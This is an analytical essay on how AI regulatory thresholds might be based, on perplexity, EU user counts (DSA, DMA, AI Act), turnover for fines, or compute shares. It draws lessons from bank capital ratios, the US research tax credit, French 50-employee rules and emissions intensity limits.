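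A wait of 60 to 90 days is useful only if someone uses the time. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects to Amodei's broader position that good operations and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If Amodei is right, a few months of testing between generations is about the right remedy. Someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to control much more capable systems would want progress to stop at some level until researchers learn how.

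The common limits that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed, based partly on perplexity, are closer to that. If a model gave the tokens that actually came next in a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 on them, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so the rule would prohibit any model from going below a minimum of, say, 4 on a test text the developers had agreed on.

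A limit on how low a model's perplexity may go would apply however the developer lowered it. More chips, better algorithms and cleaner data all reduce perplexity, so a lab couldn't stay inside the limit by replacing one with another, as it could under a cap on training compute. But models that divide text into longer tokens tend to have a higher perplexity on the same text, so developers would have to measure it per character. The test text would also have to stay secret, because a model that had seen it in training would have a misleadingly low perplexity on it.

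The more serious weakness is that perplexity mainly reflects pre-training. As DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed, reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics, without necessarily improving its prediction of ordinary text. A lab at the perplexity limit could keep adding reasoning training, longer thinking and better tools. Pachocki's "partly" is therefore an important qualification, because a limit based on perplexity alone would miss the kind of progress that has already made training compute a weaker measure.

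## Users and turnover as bases for deployment thresholds

Deployment thresholds depend on how many people use a service, and sometimes on its owner's turnover, whereas a limit on perplexity would apply to a model even if nobody outside the company used it. The main deployment threshold in force is in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on how online services handle illegal content and other harms to the public. Its strictest duties, which include yearly risk assessments and outside audits, apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

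### A tenth of the population

The DSA set its user threshold at 45 million people, or 10% of the EU's population, because a service's risks may have a disproportionate impact once the service reaches a significant share of the population. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, the Commission must change the number only if the EU's population moves at least 5% away from its 2020 level. The Commission then resets it to 10% of the population, rounded to the nearest million. If the population fell from about 447 million to 420 million, the threshold would drop to 42 million. Because populations change slowly, this threshold needs much less updating than one set in FLOP.

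Each service has its own user count, averaged over six months. If a company has two apps with 30 million users each, both fall below the threshold of 45 million, even if no one uses both. Several websites can make up one service. *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), a case about the designation of Amazon's store, describes a single store that customers can reach through amazon.fr, amazon.de, amazon.com.be and other sites. If each site counted separately, the Belgian one would be unlikely to reach the threshold, since Belgium has only 12 million people. The treatment of different functions under one brand is less clear. DSA Observatory's *Average monthly active recipients in the DSA* gives the example of Facebook and TikTok, which might count users of their advertising tools together with those of their main feeds or separately.

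Who counts as a user depends on the type of service. On a platform, anyone who sees the content counts, including someone who scrolls through listings without logging in or buying anything. Traders and advertisers count too. On a search engine, only people who submit a query and see the results count, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023). Companies should count a person with two devices once where possible, but the law gives them no right to track people for this purpose. They may exclude bots they can identify.

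The Commission could lay down a detailed counting method but has not done so. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes how much this mattered for Stripchat, an adult video site. Its owner removed duplicate visitors, then deducted 49% for people who had looked at only one page, and reported about 31 million users. The Commission refused the deduction, objecting that the figure for unique visitors already excluded such people. Its own total was about 62 million, which put the site well above the threshold instead of well below it.

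The owner later revised its figure to 37 million, but the General Court ruled in October 2026 that a correction made after the designation could not undo it. The Court also held that the law can be certain enough without prescribing a method. PYMNTS's *Stripchat Loses EU Court Fight Over Digital Services Act Classification* dates the designation to December 2023, almost three years before the ruling.

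### ChatGPT's search users

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives them until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive the designation, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI's figures were well above the threshold, but Roblox had reported 46.6 million users, so a count only 4% lower would have put it below the threshold.

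| Reporting date or end of period | Monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first two figures appear in The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. By September 2025, the user count was 2.7 times the threshold. The Commission designated the service 11 months later, and OpenAI then had four months to comply, so the duties start about 15 months after the end of that reporting period. At the fourfold annual growth that Epoch AI estimated, OpenAI's compute would grow more than fivefold in that time.

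These counts include only people who use ChatGPT's web search. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* quotes the Commission as calling ChatGPT "a hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. Stan (2026) explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the DSA therefore probably covers a request for the names of local election candidates, but may not cover a conversation about which of them to vote for.

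The gap may be smaller. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) observe that the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They also think the chat function could be a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of search. But a chatbot that never searched the web could have 200 million users without meeting the definition of a search engine. The Commission would then have to show that the chatbot was a platform, or leave it outside this tier.

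### Adding the company's turnover

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on competition in digital markets, uses both the number of users of one service and the size of the whole business. It presumes that a company is a *gatekeeper*, one that other businesses depend on to reach their customers, if it passes a financial test and a user test. The financial test requires EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. The company must also offer the service in at least three member states. The user test requires the service to have at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years.

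The financial test covers the whole *undertaking*, which includes all the companies in a group, while the user test covers a single service. Suppose two search engines each have 50 million end users and 12,000 business users. One is independent and has a turnover of €200 million, and the other belongs to a supermarket chain with a turnover of €10 billion. Both pass the user test. The supermarket chain's search engine also passes the financial test because the group's grocery sales count towards turnover. The independent one fails it unless investors value it very highly, although the DSA would cover both.

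This difference suits the laws' aims. Group turnover is relevant to market power because a rich owner can subsidise a service until competitors give up, whereas misleading content reaches the same number of people whoever owns the service. The DMA also avoids treating everything a rich group owns as a gateway. *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), an article by the law firm Macfarlanes, reports that the Commission designated Alphabet for eight separate services, including Google Search, Maps and YouTube.

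Vermeulen and Lemoine think that a DMA designation for ChatGPT is no longer far-fetched, because the law covers search engines even though it does not list generative AI. Investors value OpenAI at many times €75 billion, so whether the law presumes it should be designated depends on the user test. ChatGPT search had only 11.2 million EU users in October 2024, which means 2025 is the first year it could have passed. The presumption therefore could not apply before the end of 2027, though the Commission can designate a company earlier after a market investigation.

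### Business users and companion apps

The EU AI Act also has a user threshold, but reaching it does not trigger duties automatically. The Commission must still decide whether to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. One criterion is the model's impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Another is the number of registered end users, for which the Annex gives no figure.

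Counting registered businesses can misstate how widely a model is used. A bank that gives a model to 50,000 employees counts as one business, and so does a bakery with two employees. A model that anyone can download and run may have no registered users, even if many companies depend on it.

China's internet regulator proposed much lower thresholds for AI services that imitate human personalities, such as companion apps. Under its December 2025 draft, a provider would have to carry out a security assessment on reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The draft also required an assessment at launch, so a provider whose service became popular would have had to assess it again. The final rules took effect in July 2026, and their figures may differ from the draft's. The draft's monthly threshold is less than 0.01% of China's population of 1.4 billion. A threshold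 this low makes sense if the concern is that users become emotionally dependent on an app, since that can hurt a person even if few others use the app.

| Rule | User threshold | Company's size | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users of one service | Not counted | Commission designates the service, which then has extra duties |
| Digital Markets Act | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users of one service | €7.5 billion in EU turnover or €75 billion in market value, for the group | Presumption that the company is a gatekeeper |
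| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 registered business users of one model | Not counted | Presumption of high market impact, one factor in a designation |
| China's draft rules, December 2025 | One million registered or 100,000 monthly users | Not counted | Security assessment |

### Turnover as the base for fines

Legislators also use turnover to set the largest fine a company can receive. Under the DSA, the maximum for most breaches is 6% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year. The EU AI Act's maximum for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies when turnover is below €500 million, so even a lab with no sales can be fined. But for a lab with no sales that has raised €3 billion from investors, that maximum is only 0.5% of the money raised.

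A larger base raises the maximum fine but loosens a cap on a share of compute. If a lab with €1 billion in turnover belongs to a group with €300 billion, a maximum fine of 3% is €30 million based on the lab's turnover and €9 billion based on the group's.

The Commission faced this choice with X, the social network that Elon Musk controls. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that officials were considering whether Musk himself was the provider, which would let them count the revenue of other companies he controlled, such as SpaceX, when calculating the maximum fine. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA, for misleading users with paid blue checkmarks about whether accounts were genuine, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstructing researchers' access to public data.

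*What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) analyses the European Commission's decision on X, which a committee of the US House of Representatives released. The Commission addressed the decision to X's main company in the EU, the two holding companies above it, and Musk. It reasoned that a provider can consist of several companies and a controlling shareholder if they form a single economic unit. It also applied a presumption from competition law that a parent with 100% of a subsidiary's shares controls the subsidiary's behaviour, unless the parent can show otherwise. One of the holding companies, X.AI Holdings, also owned xAI, so the parent of a frontier AI developer was liable for breaches on a social network. The decision was not addressed to SpaceX.

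The wider definition may not have affected the amount of the fine. Turnover set only the upper limit of 6%, and €120 million is within that limit if turnover is at least €2 billion, which X alone was probably earning. *EU kaznila X, kompaniju Ilona Maska sa 140 miliona dolara*, a report in the Bosnian newspaper Avaz, says that the Commission explained the fine by citing the scope, impact and duration of the breaches. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) reports that the Commission has declined to publish the decision itself, partly because it fears that companies would cooperate less.

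The choice of base matters more for large fines. Search Engine Journal reports that the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million under the DSA in July 2026, which would require a turnover of at least €9.2 billion. Suppose X earns €2.5 billion and SpaceX earns €12.5 billion. The Commission could fine X up to €150 million based on X's turnover alone, or up to €900 million based on the combined turnover. SpaceX has taken over xAI since the decision, so it is now also a parent of X. In a future case, the Commission could include SpaceX through the ordinary chain of ownership, without treating Musk as part of the provider.

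Naming the parent companies also makes them liable for payment, which is one of Shavell's remedies for subsidiaries that cannot pay for the harm they do. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied in September to support the company. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US clashes with EU over $136 million fine*, a senior official at the department accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies that don't operate in the EU. The Commission says it will defend the fine. If the Court accepts the Commission's definition of a provider, the Commission would have a strong argument for counting group turnover under the AI Act too.

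### What a user count misses

User numbers are a sensible measure of harms that affect people individually. If a chatbot gives seriously harmful advice to one user in 100,000 each month, a service with 185.6 million users harms about 1,900 people a month, while a service with 100,000 users harms one. But some of the most worrying uses of AI involve very few users.

Comparing them with a public chatbot requires a common unit. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, produces 50 tokens a second. Over 30 days without a break, it produces about 130 million. The average number of agents running is then:

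agents = tokens produced in a month / 130 million

The table applies this to four hypothetical uses of the same model. For the chatbot, the last column gives the number of such agents that would produce as much text as it does.

| Use | Monthly users | Tokens a month | Agents running on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | 50 million | 1 trillion | 7,700 |
| Developer's own research | None outside the company | 3.9 trillion | 30,000 |
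| One business customer with many agents | 1 | 1.3 trillion | 10,000 |
| Security firms using a version without safeguards | 40 | 13 billion | 100 |

A threshold of 45 million users covers only the chatbot, even though the developer's own agents produce almost four times as much output as it does and might be building the next model. The business customer's agents also produce more than the whole chatbot, but the customer counts as only one user. If the agents visited someone else's search engine, its operator could exclude them from its user count as bots.

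Measuring inference compute would show both use by customers and use inside the company. Dean and Larsen's disclosure would provide the figures for both, whereas Anthropic's prospectus separates out only inference for customers. A regulator could reasonably want more inference for customers, as the AI Futures Project does, and less inside the company, but a threshold on total inference would count the two together. The threshold would also need revision as models became cheaper to run.

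The number of agents is closer to the amount of work a developer or customer can automate. An auditor could use Dean and Larsen's logs to count the agents doing research, but Dean and Larsen do not propose a threshold in agents, and none of the laws above has one. An auditor counting agents directly would also have to decide whether an agent that starts a hundred helpers is one agent or 101. The average in the formula avoids this problem by measuring total work, but it depends on the assumed speed. At 100 tokens a second, the same developer would have 15,000 agents instead of 30,000, each working twice as fast.

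None of these counts singles out the security firms, which come last in tokens and agents and have far too few users to meet any threshold above. Their use is risky because of their *degree of access*, meaning what a user can make the model do, with which tools, and with which safeguards switched off. SB 53's reports on internal use and Amodei's waiting period already take some account of access. Neither measures it numerically, and a rule may not need to. A regulator could require tests before the first outside customer gets a model without its usual safeguards. Officials would have to define those safeguards carefully, or a developer could remove them one at a time and call each version normal.

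## Evidence from banking, tax, employment and emissions rules

No AI threshold has been in force long enough for researchers to measure how developers respond to its base. Bank supervisors, tax authorities, and labour and environmental regulators have a much longer record of choosing between fixed thresholds and thresholds defined as shares, and economists have studied how firms responded.

### Total assets or risk-weighted assets

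A bank's *capital* is roughly what its shareholders would have left after it paid its debts. Losses come out of capital first, so supervisors require a minimum amount in proportion to the bank's assets. They measure those assets in two ways. The *leverage ratio* divides capital by total assets, and the *risk-weighted ratio* divides it by a smaller total in which safer assets count for less.

Suppose a bank has $4 billion in capital and $100 billion in assets. It holds $30 billion in government bonds with a risk weight of zero, $50 billion in mortgages with a weight of 50%, and $20 billion in business loans with a weight of 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are $45 billion, so its risk-weighted ratio is 8.9% and its leverage ratio is 4%. If it replaces the business loans with $40 billion of mortgages, its risk-weighted ratio stays the same, but its total assets rise to $120 billion and its leverage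 ratio falls to 3.3%. A 4.4% loss on the mortgages would now wipe out its capital, compared with 8% before.

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 tested both measures. *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), examined about 100 banks that each had over $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 later failed or needed government intervention. The risk-weighted ratios of the failed and surviving banks did not differ significantly. The leverage ratios of the failed banks had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a difference significant at the 1% level. In a regression that included both ratios, only the leverage ratio helped predict failure.

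The result was the opposite among 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which failed. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not do so significantly. Haldane and Madouros suggest that risk may be easier to weigh at a small regional bank, or that the leverage limit American banks already faced may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets within it. If the second explanation is right, a measure that predicts danger well can get worse once it becomes a legal limit. The same could happen to training compute, which became known as a good guide to capability when no developer had a legal reason to keep it low.

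Other studies agree about large banks. Yang's *Predicting bank failures* analyses 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and finds that the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones. *Bank Capital* (Demirguc-Kunt, Detragiache and Merrouche, 2013) examines share prices in several countries instead of failures. It finds that capital made little difference to banks' share returns before the crisis, but that better-capitalised banks did better during it, and that this relationship was stronger for the leverage ratio than for the risk-adjusted one. Aikman and co-authors also report that simple indicators often outperformed complex ones across large banks in several countries, though some of the team did the research behind the 2012 speech. All this evidence comes from a single crisis.

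The first Basel Accord, a 1988 international agreement on bank capital, had five risk weights, and a supervisor could check a bank's ratio with pen and paper. Later versions let banks calculate their own weights with internal models, and a large bank might have to estimate several million parameters from a few decades of data at most. Haldane and Madouros argue that this complexity gave banks almost unlimited room to exploit the rules. Effective compute has a similar weakness, since only the developer can work out how much its algorithms have improved. A regulator who let developers weight their own operations could expect some of them to understate their totals.

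The current agreement, Basel III, uses both ratios. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) explain that the risk-weighted ratio requires more capital for riskier activities, while the leverage ratio limits a bank's overall size relative to its capital. *The leverage ratio over the cycle* (Brei and Gambacorta, 2014) uses data from 14 advanced economies to show that the leverage ratio is the tighter constraint in booms and the looser one in recessions.

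A leverage limit on its own gives banks a reason to replace safe assets with risky ones. Grill, Lang and Smith find in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability* that banks constrained by such a limit take slightly more risk, but that their extra capital more than offsets it. A cap on raw research compute could also increase risk, because developers would favour the methods that gain the most capability per operation, such as reasoning training. They would have no extra capital to offset that risk, so the case for a second, weighted limit is stronger in AI than in banking, if anyone can find the right weights.

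### One borrower, one bank, one group

Supervisors also limit how much a bank may lend to one borrower, and the base is the bank's own capital. An American national bank may generally lend one borrower no more than 15% of its capital, plus another 10% against easily sold collateral. The Basel limit is usually 25% of a bank's core capital. At 15%, the bank with $4 billion in capital could lend one company $600 million and keep operating even if the company repaid nothing.

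Capital is a sensible base for this limit because it absorbs losses, so a bank that doubles its capital can safely make a loan twice as large. A similar limit on AI developers, such as "no training run may use more than a tenth of the developer's yearly compute", would lack this justification, because doubling the developer's yearly compute would double the largest permitted run without making the developer better able to pay for an accident. A closer copy of the banking rule would require that the damage a model could plausibly do not exceed a set share of the developer's assets and insurance, but nobody can estimate that damage well.

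The lending rules also add up loans to connected borrowers. Under the Basel standard, companies can be connected by common control or because financial trouble at one would probably spread to the other. A supplier that sells nearly everything to one carmaker may therefore be counted together with the carmaker, even if they have no owners in common. This test is broader than SB 53's definition of an affiliate. A comparable test in AI could connect a developer to an independent company that makes training data only for that developer, which would help prevent one way of evading a research cap.

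Capital rules apply to a banking group as a whole and normally also to each bank in it. Supervisors check the group because it could otherwise count the same capital twice. If a parent bank with $10 billion in capital spends $4 billion of it on shares in a new subsidiary bank, the two banks' separate accounts show $14 billion in capital, although outside investors supplied only $10 billion. Combining the accounts removes the extra $4 billion. Checking the whole group also lets supervisors see risks that a bank has moved to a sister company. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which regulators closed in 1991, had divided its business between companies in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and no single supervisor oversaw all of it.

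Supervisors check each bank in a group separately because the group may have plenty of capital, but not in the bank that needs it. The healthy parts of the group may have no duty to rescue a failing bank, and a foreign government may stop money from leaving its country.

Checking both levels would not be enough to make a share cap on AI research work. If a 20% cap applied to the lab with 100 units of compute, to its sister companies and to the whole group with 500, the lab could use 20 units for research and its sisters could use 80 of their 400. The group could therefore still use 100 units for research, as much as the lab's entire compute.

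The Basel rules offer a precedent for leaving a group's advertising systems out of the base of a research cap. A banking group's consolidated accounts include most of its other financial companies but generally leave out insurance subsidiaries. The group instead deducts its investment in the insurer from its capital. Banks and supervisors already work with this boundary, which suggests that a similar one for compute would be practical, although it is easier to tell an insurer from a bank than to classify chips whose use changes during the day.

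### A research credit based on a firm's own past

In 1981 the United States introduced a tax credit for companies that increased their research. The credit was 25% of qualifying research spending above a base, which was normally the company's average over the previous three years. Congress hoped to reward additional research without paying for work that companies would have done anyway.

This base undid most of the incentive. An extra dollar of research earned a company 25 cents at once, but it also raised the base by 33 cents in each of the next three years, which cost the company 8.3 cents of credit each time. Without interest, the gain and the losses would cancel out. At a discount rate of 10%, the company kept about 4 cents:

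25 − (25/3) × (1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + 1/1.1³) ≈ 4.3 cents

*R&D Tax Policy During the 1980s* (Hall, 1993) found much the same in practice. Its sample of about 1,000 manufacturing firms a year covered roughly 85% of the research that industry both funded and carried out. The tax credit's official rate was 25% until 1985 and 20% afterwards, but its effective rate was around 4% until 1990.

For some firms, spending more on research reduced the total value of the credit over time. The base could never be less than half of current spending, so a firm that had more than doubled its research earned only 12.5 cents on an extra dollar. It could then lose 20.7 cents in present value over the next three years. A firm spending less than its base earned nothing on the extra dollar but still raised its future bases. Hall calculates that between 18% and 31% of firms faced a negative credit rate in a given year,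 although they did only 6% to 14% of the research.

An early study by Eisner, Albert and Sullivan (1984) covered 1980 to 1982 and included 592 firms that did about 80% of private industrial research. Hall reports that they found no reliable evidence that the credit had increased total research spending. They also found that 35% of their sample could not use the credit in 1982. With more years of data, Hall found that a 1% fall in the after-tax price of research raised spending by about 1% in the short run, so the credit produced more research than it cost in lost tax. The two findings are compatible, because a real response to a 4% incentive is hard to detect in two years of data. If firms had received the whole 25%, the effect might have been several times larger.

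Starting in 1990, Congress set each firm's base for the research tax credit by multiplying its ratio of research to sales between 1984 and 1988 by its current sales. A firm with a historical ratio of 5% and current sales of $200 million had a base of $10 million. If it spent $14 million on research, it received a credit of 20% of the extra $4 million. Research spending no longer raised a firm's later bases. The average effective credit rate rose from 2.2% in 1989 to 7.7% in 1990, and negative rates disappeared.

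The new base also had drawbacks. The share of firms below their base rose from 25% to 38%, and the credit gave these firms no incentive. Start-ups had no sales history, so the law assigned them a ratio of 3%. The comparison also became less relevant over time. *Fixing the Research Credit*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a law under which a firm still earned the regular credit by being more research-intensive than it had been in the 1980s. In 2006 Congress added an option that uses half of the firm's average over the last three years, which brings back the old problem in a milder form.

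The same arithmetic would apply to a subsidy for AI safety research above a developer's recent average. Because of the ratchet effect, a government that offered 25% would in effect pay about 4%. The 1990 repair suggests a way to write a safety floor. A regulator could take the share of compute that each developer gave to safety research in a fixed year, such as 2025, and apply it to the developer's current compute. The floor would grow with the developer's compute, and doing more safety research now would not raise it. But developers that gave the smallest share in 2025 would face the lowest requirement, so the rule would also need a minimum share for everyone.

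AI developers could probably exploit a moving base more easily than the firms in Hall's sample. At least half of a typical research budget in the 1980s went to the salaries of scientists and engineers, whom a firm can't hire and dismiss every year to suit the tax rules. An AI lab can move chips between uses within a day.

### French firms with 49 employees

French employment law sets an important fixed threshold at 50 employees. A firm that reaches it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee, and share profits with its staff, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, use tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these duties cost.

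In most countries, the number of firms falls smoothly as their size increases. In France, there is a bulge just below 50 employees, followed by a sharp drop. About 12% of the firms with 49 employees still had exactly 49 a year later, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52. Firms just below the threshold are also unusually productive for their size, which suggests that some would have grown without it.

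Garicano and colleagues estimate the cost from the shape of this distribution. A fixed cost per firm should produce a bulge below the line and a gap above it, but leave the number of very large firms unchanged. If the cost rises with every employee, there should be fewer firms at all sizes above the line. French manufacturing shows the second pattern, with a gap up to about 59 employees and fewer firms than expected beyond it. In their main estimate, the duties act like a 2.3% tax on labour.

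That number ranges from 0.7% to 5.9%, depending on how quickly returns are assumed to diminish as a firm grows. The estimated loss to the economy is 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages can fall freely, and it leaves out possible benefits such as fewer accidents at work. The bunching doesn't depend on these assumptions, but it is less clear that it would occur in other countries, since studies of Italy, India and Sri Lanka found that such rules had little effect on the overall distribution of firm sizes.

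A compute threshold should have its strongest effect on developers who are only slightly above it. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP could stay below California's line by cutting a tenth of the compute, with hardly any loss of capability. A leading developer planning 10^27 FLOP would have to cut 90%, so it will cross the line and accept the duties. Most duties in SB 53 are a fixed cost per company or per model, so by the French reasoning they should not discourage developers from growing much larger once they have crossed. By contrast, a floor that required 25% of compute for safety research would cost more as a developer grew.

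Companies are less likely to bunch at the $500 million revenue line, because a successful AI company will not stay near it for long. A firm whose revenue doubles every year goes from 10% below the line to 10% above it in about three and a half months.

It would be hard to prove that any developer is bunching. The French study had data on about 200,000 manufacturing firms a year, while Epoch's list has only 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated compute is just below that line, as it would be if the model were designed to avoid the European rules, but some models whose developers never thought about the rules are also just below it. Drafters can reduce the temptation to stay below the line by phasing in duties over a range of sizes, so that crossing it does not trigger them all at once.

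### Absolute caps and limits per unit of output

Environmental regulators have long used both absolute limits and relative ones, which are often called *intensity limits*. Since 1995, the United States has capped the total tons of sulphur dioxide its power plants may emit. When it phased out lead in petrol, it limited the grams of lead per gallon, so the permitted total rose and fell with the amount of petrol refiners produced.

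*Absolute vs. Intensity Limits for CO2 Emission Control*, by Sue Wing, Ellerman and Song, shows that an absolute cap on emissions and a limit per dollar of output differ in effect only if output turns out higher or lower than expected. A country that expects an output of $1 trillion and wants to emit 400 million tons can adopt a cap of 400 million tons or a limit of 0.4 kilograms per dollar. If output is 10% higher than expected, the per-dollar limit allows 440 million tons.

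The same holds for AI. If everyone knew that a developer's fleet would triple every year, capping research at 20% of the fleet would be identical to setting an absolute cap that tripled every year. Few people would openly propose an absolute cap that grew that fast as a way to slow AI down.

Newell and Pizer (2008), in *Indexed Regulation*, work out which limit is better when the future is uncertain. They compare each with the ideal amount of emissions, meaning the amount a regulator would choose after learning how expensive it is to cut them. An intensity limit is helpful if high output tends to coincide with high costs of cutting, because it then relaxes when compliance is hardest. It is harmful if output jumps around for unrelated reasons. The intensity limit does better, approximately, when:

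*v*(output) / (*ρ* × *v*(ideal emissions)) < 2

Here *v* is the standard deviation of a quantity divided by its mean, and *ρ* is the correlation between output and unexpected costs of cutting emissions. To see where the 2 comes from, suppose that, given this year's output, the best response would be to allow 10 more tons. A fixed cap allows no extra tons, which is 10 too few, and an intensity limit that allows 20 more is 10 too many, so the two are equally good. If the intensity limit allows more than 20, the fixed cap is better. The table gives three invented cases.

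| Variation in output | Variation in ideal emissions | Correlation | Left-hand side | Better limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 0.9 | 1.7 | Intensity limit |
| 3% | 2% | 0.5 | 3.0 | Absolute cap |
| 6% | 2% | 0.9 | 3.3 | Absolute cap |

Newell and Pizer apply the test to countries' carbon dioxide emissions and GDP and find that neither type of limit is better for every country. Intensity limits suit countries whose GDP is fairly stable and closely tied to emissions.

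For a cap on AI research, the developer's fleet takes the place of output. Fleets grow unpredictably, often because customers want more of the product, so fleet size is only weakly correlated with how much capabilities research a well-informed regulator would allow. High variation and a weak correlation both favour an absolute cap. Newell and Pizer also find that an intensity limit is less attractive when each extra unit tends to do more harm at times of high output. This favours an absolute cap too, because large fleets probably go with more capable models, which are more dangerous to improve further. However, the formula is only approximate and was designed for modest variations, not for a quantity that quadruples in a year.

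Newell and Pizer also consider a mixed rule that allows a fixed amount plus a share of output. If the regulator chooses both numbers well, this is never worse than a fixed cap. A developer might be allowed 20 units of research plus 2% of its fleet, which would come to 22, 26 and 38 units as the fleet grew from 100 to 300 to 900. The allowance would grow slowly with the fleet, so padding the fleet by 100 units would gain the developer only two more units of research. Newell and Pizer know of few, if any, such rules in practice.

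### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Banking offers the best evidence on the choice of base, but capital and compute serve different purposes. Bank capital absorbs losses and, as Demirguc-Kunt and colleagues point out, discourages risk-taking beforehand. Compute does neither, and a larger base therefore has opposite effects in the two kinds of rule. A bank that adds assets must hold more capital to cover them, while a developer that adds chips under a share cap is allowed to do more research. The success of the leverage ratio thus supports counting the risky activity itself in unweighted units until somebody can show that weighted ones work better. It does not support using total compute as the denominator of a research cap.

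Bank failures and AI accidents also differ in how much harm they can do. When a bank fails, its creditors can lose no more than they are owed, and deposit insurance and central banks can limit the damage to everyone else, though a banking crisis can still be very expensive. An AI accident could cost far more than any developer owns, and no fund exists to cover the rest. Economists learned which capital ratio worked best by comparing 37 failed banks with the survivors, but nobody should want to wait for a similar number of AI disasters to learn which thresholds work.

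There are also very few AI developers, and their record is short. Haldane and Madouros showed how much sample size matters when predicting bank failures. They drew thousands of random samples from the 8,500 American banks, used each to fit models of bank failure, and tested the models on other banks. With samples of 100 banks, a model with five indicators of a bank's health did worse than any single indicator, and worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks, it did better than that assumption, but still worse than a single measure of liquidity (a bank's cash and other assets it can sell quickly).

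About a dozen developers have trained models above 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator who fitted a complicated risk score to their record would mostly be fitting noise. That favours a simple base, such as total research compute. But a simple rule depends on picking the right measure, and Haldane and Madouros think people learn to do that through experience, which AI regulators have only begun to gain. Even people with long experience of bank failures would have found it hard to guess that liquidity alone would predict those failures better than all five indicators together.
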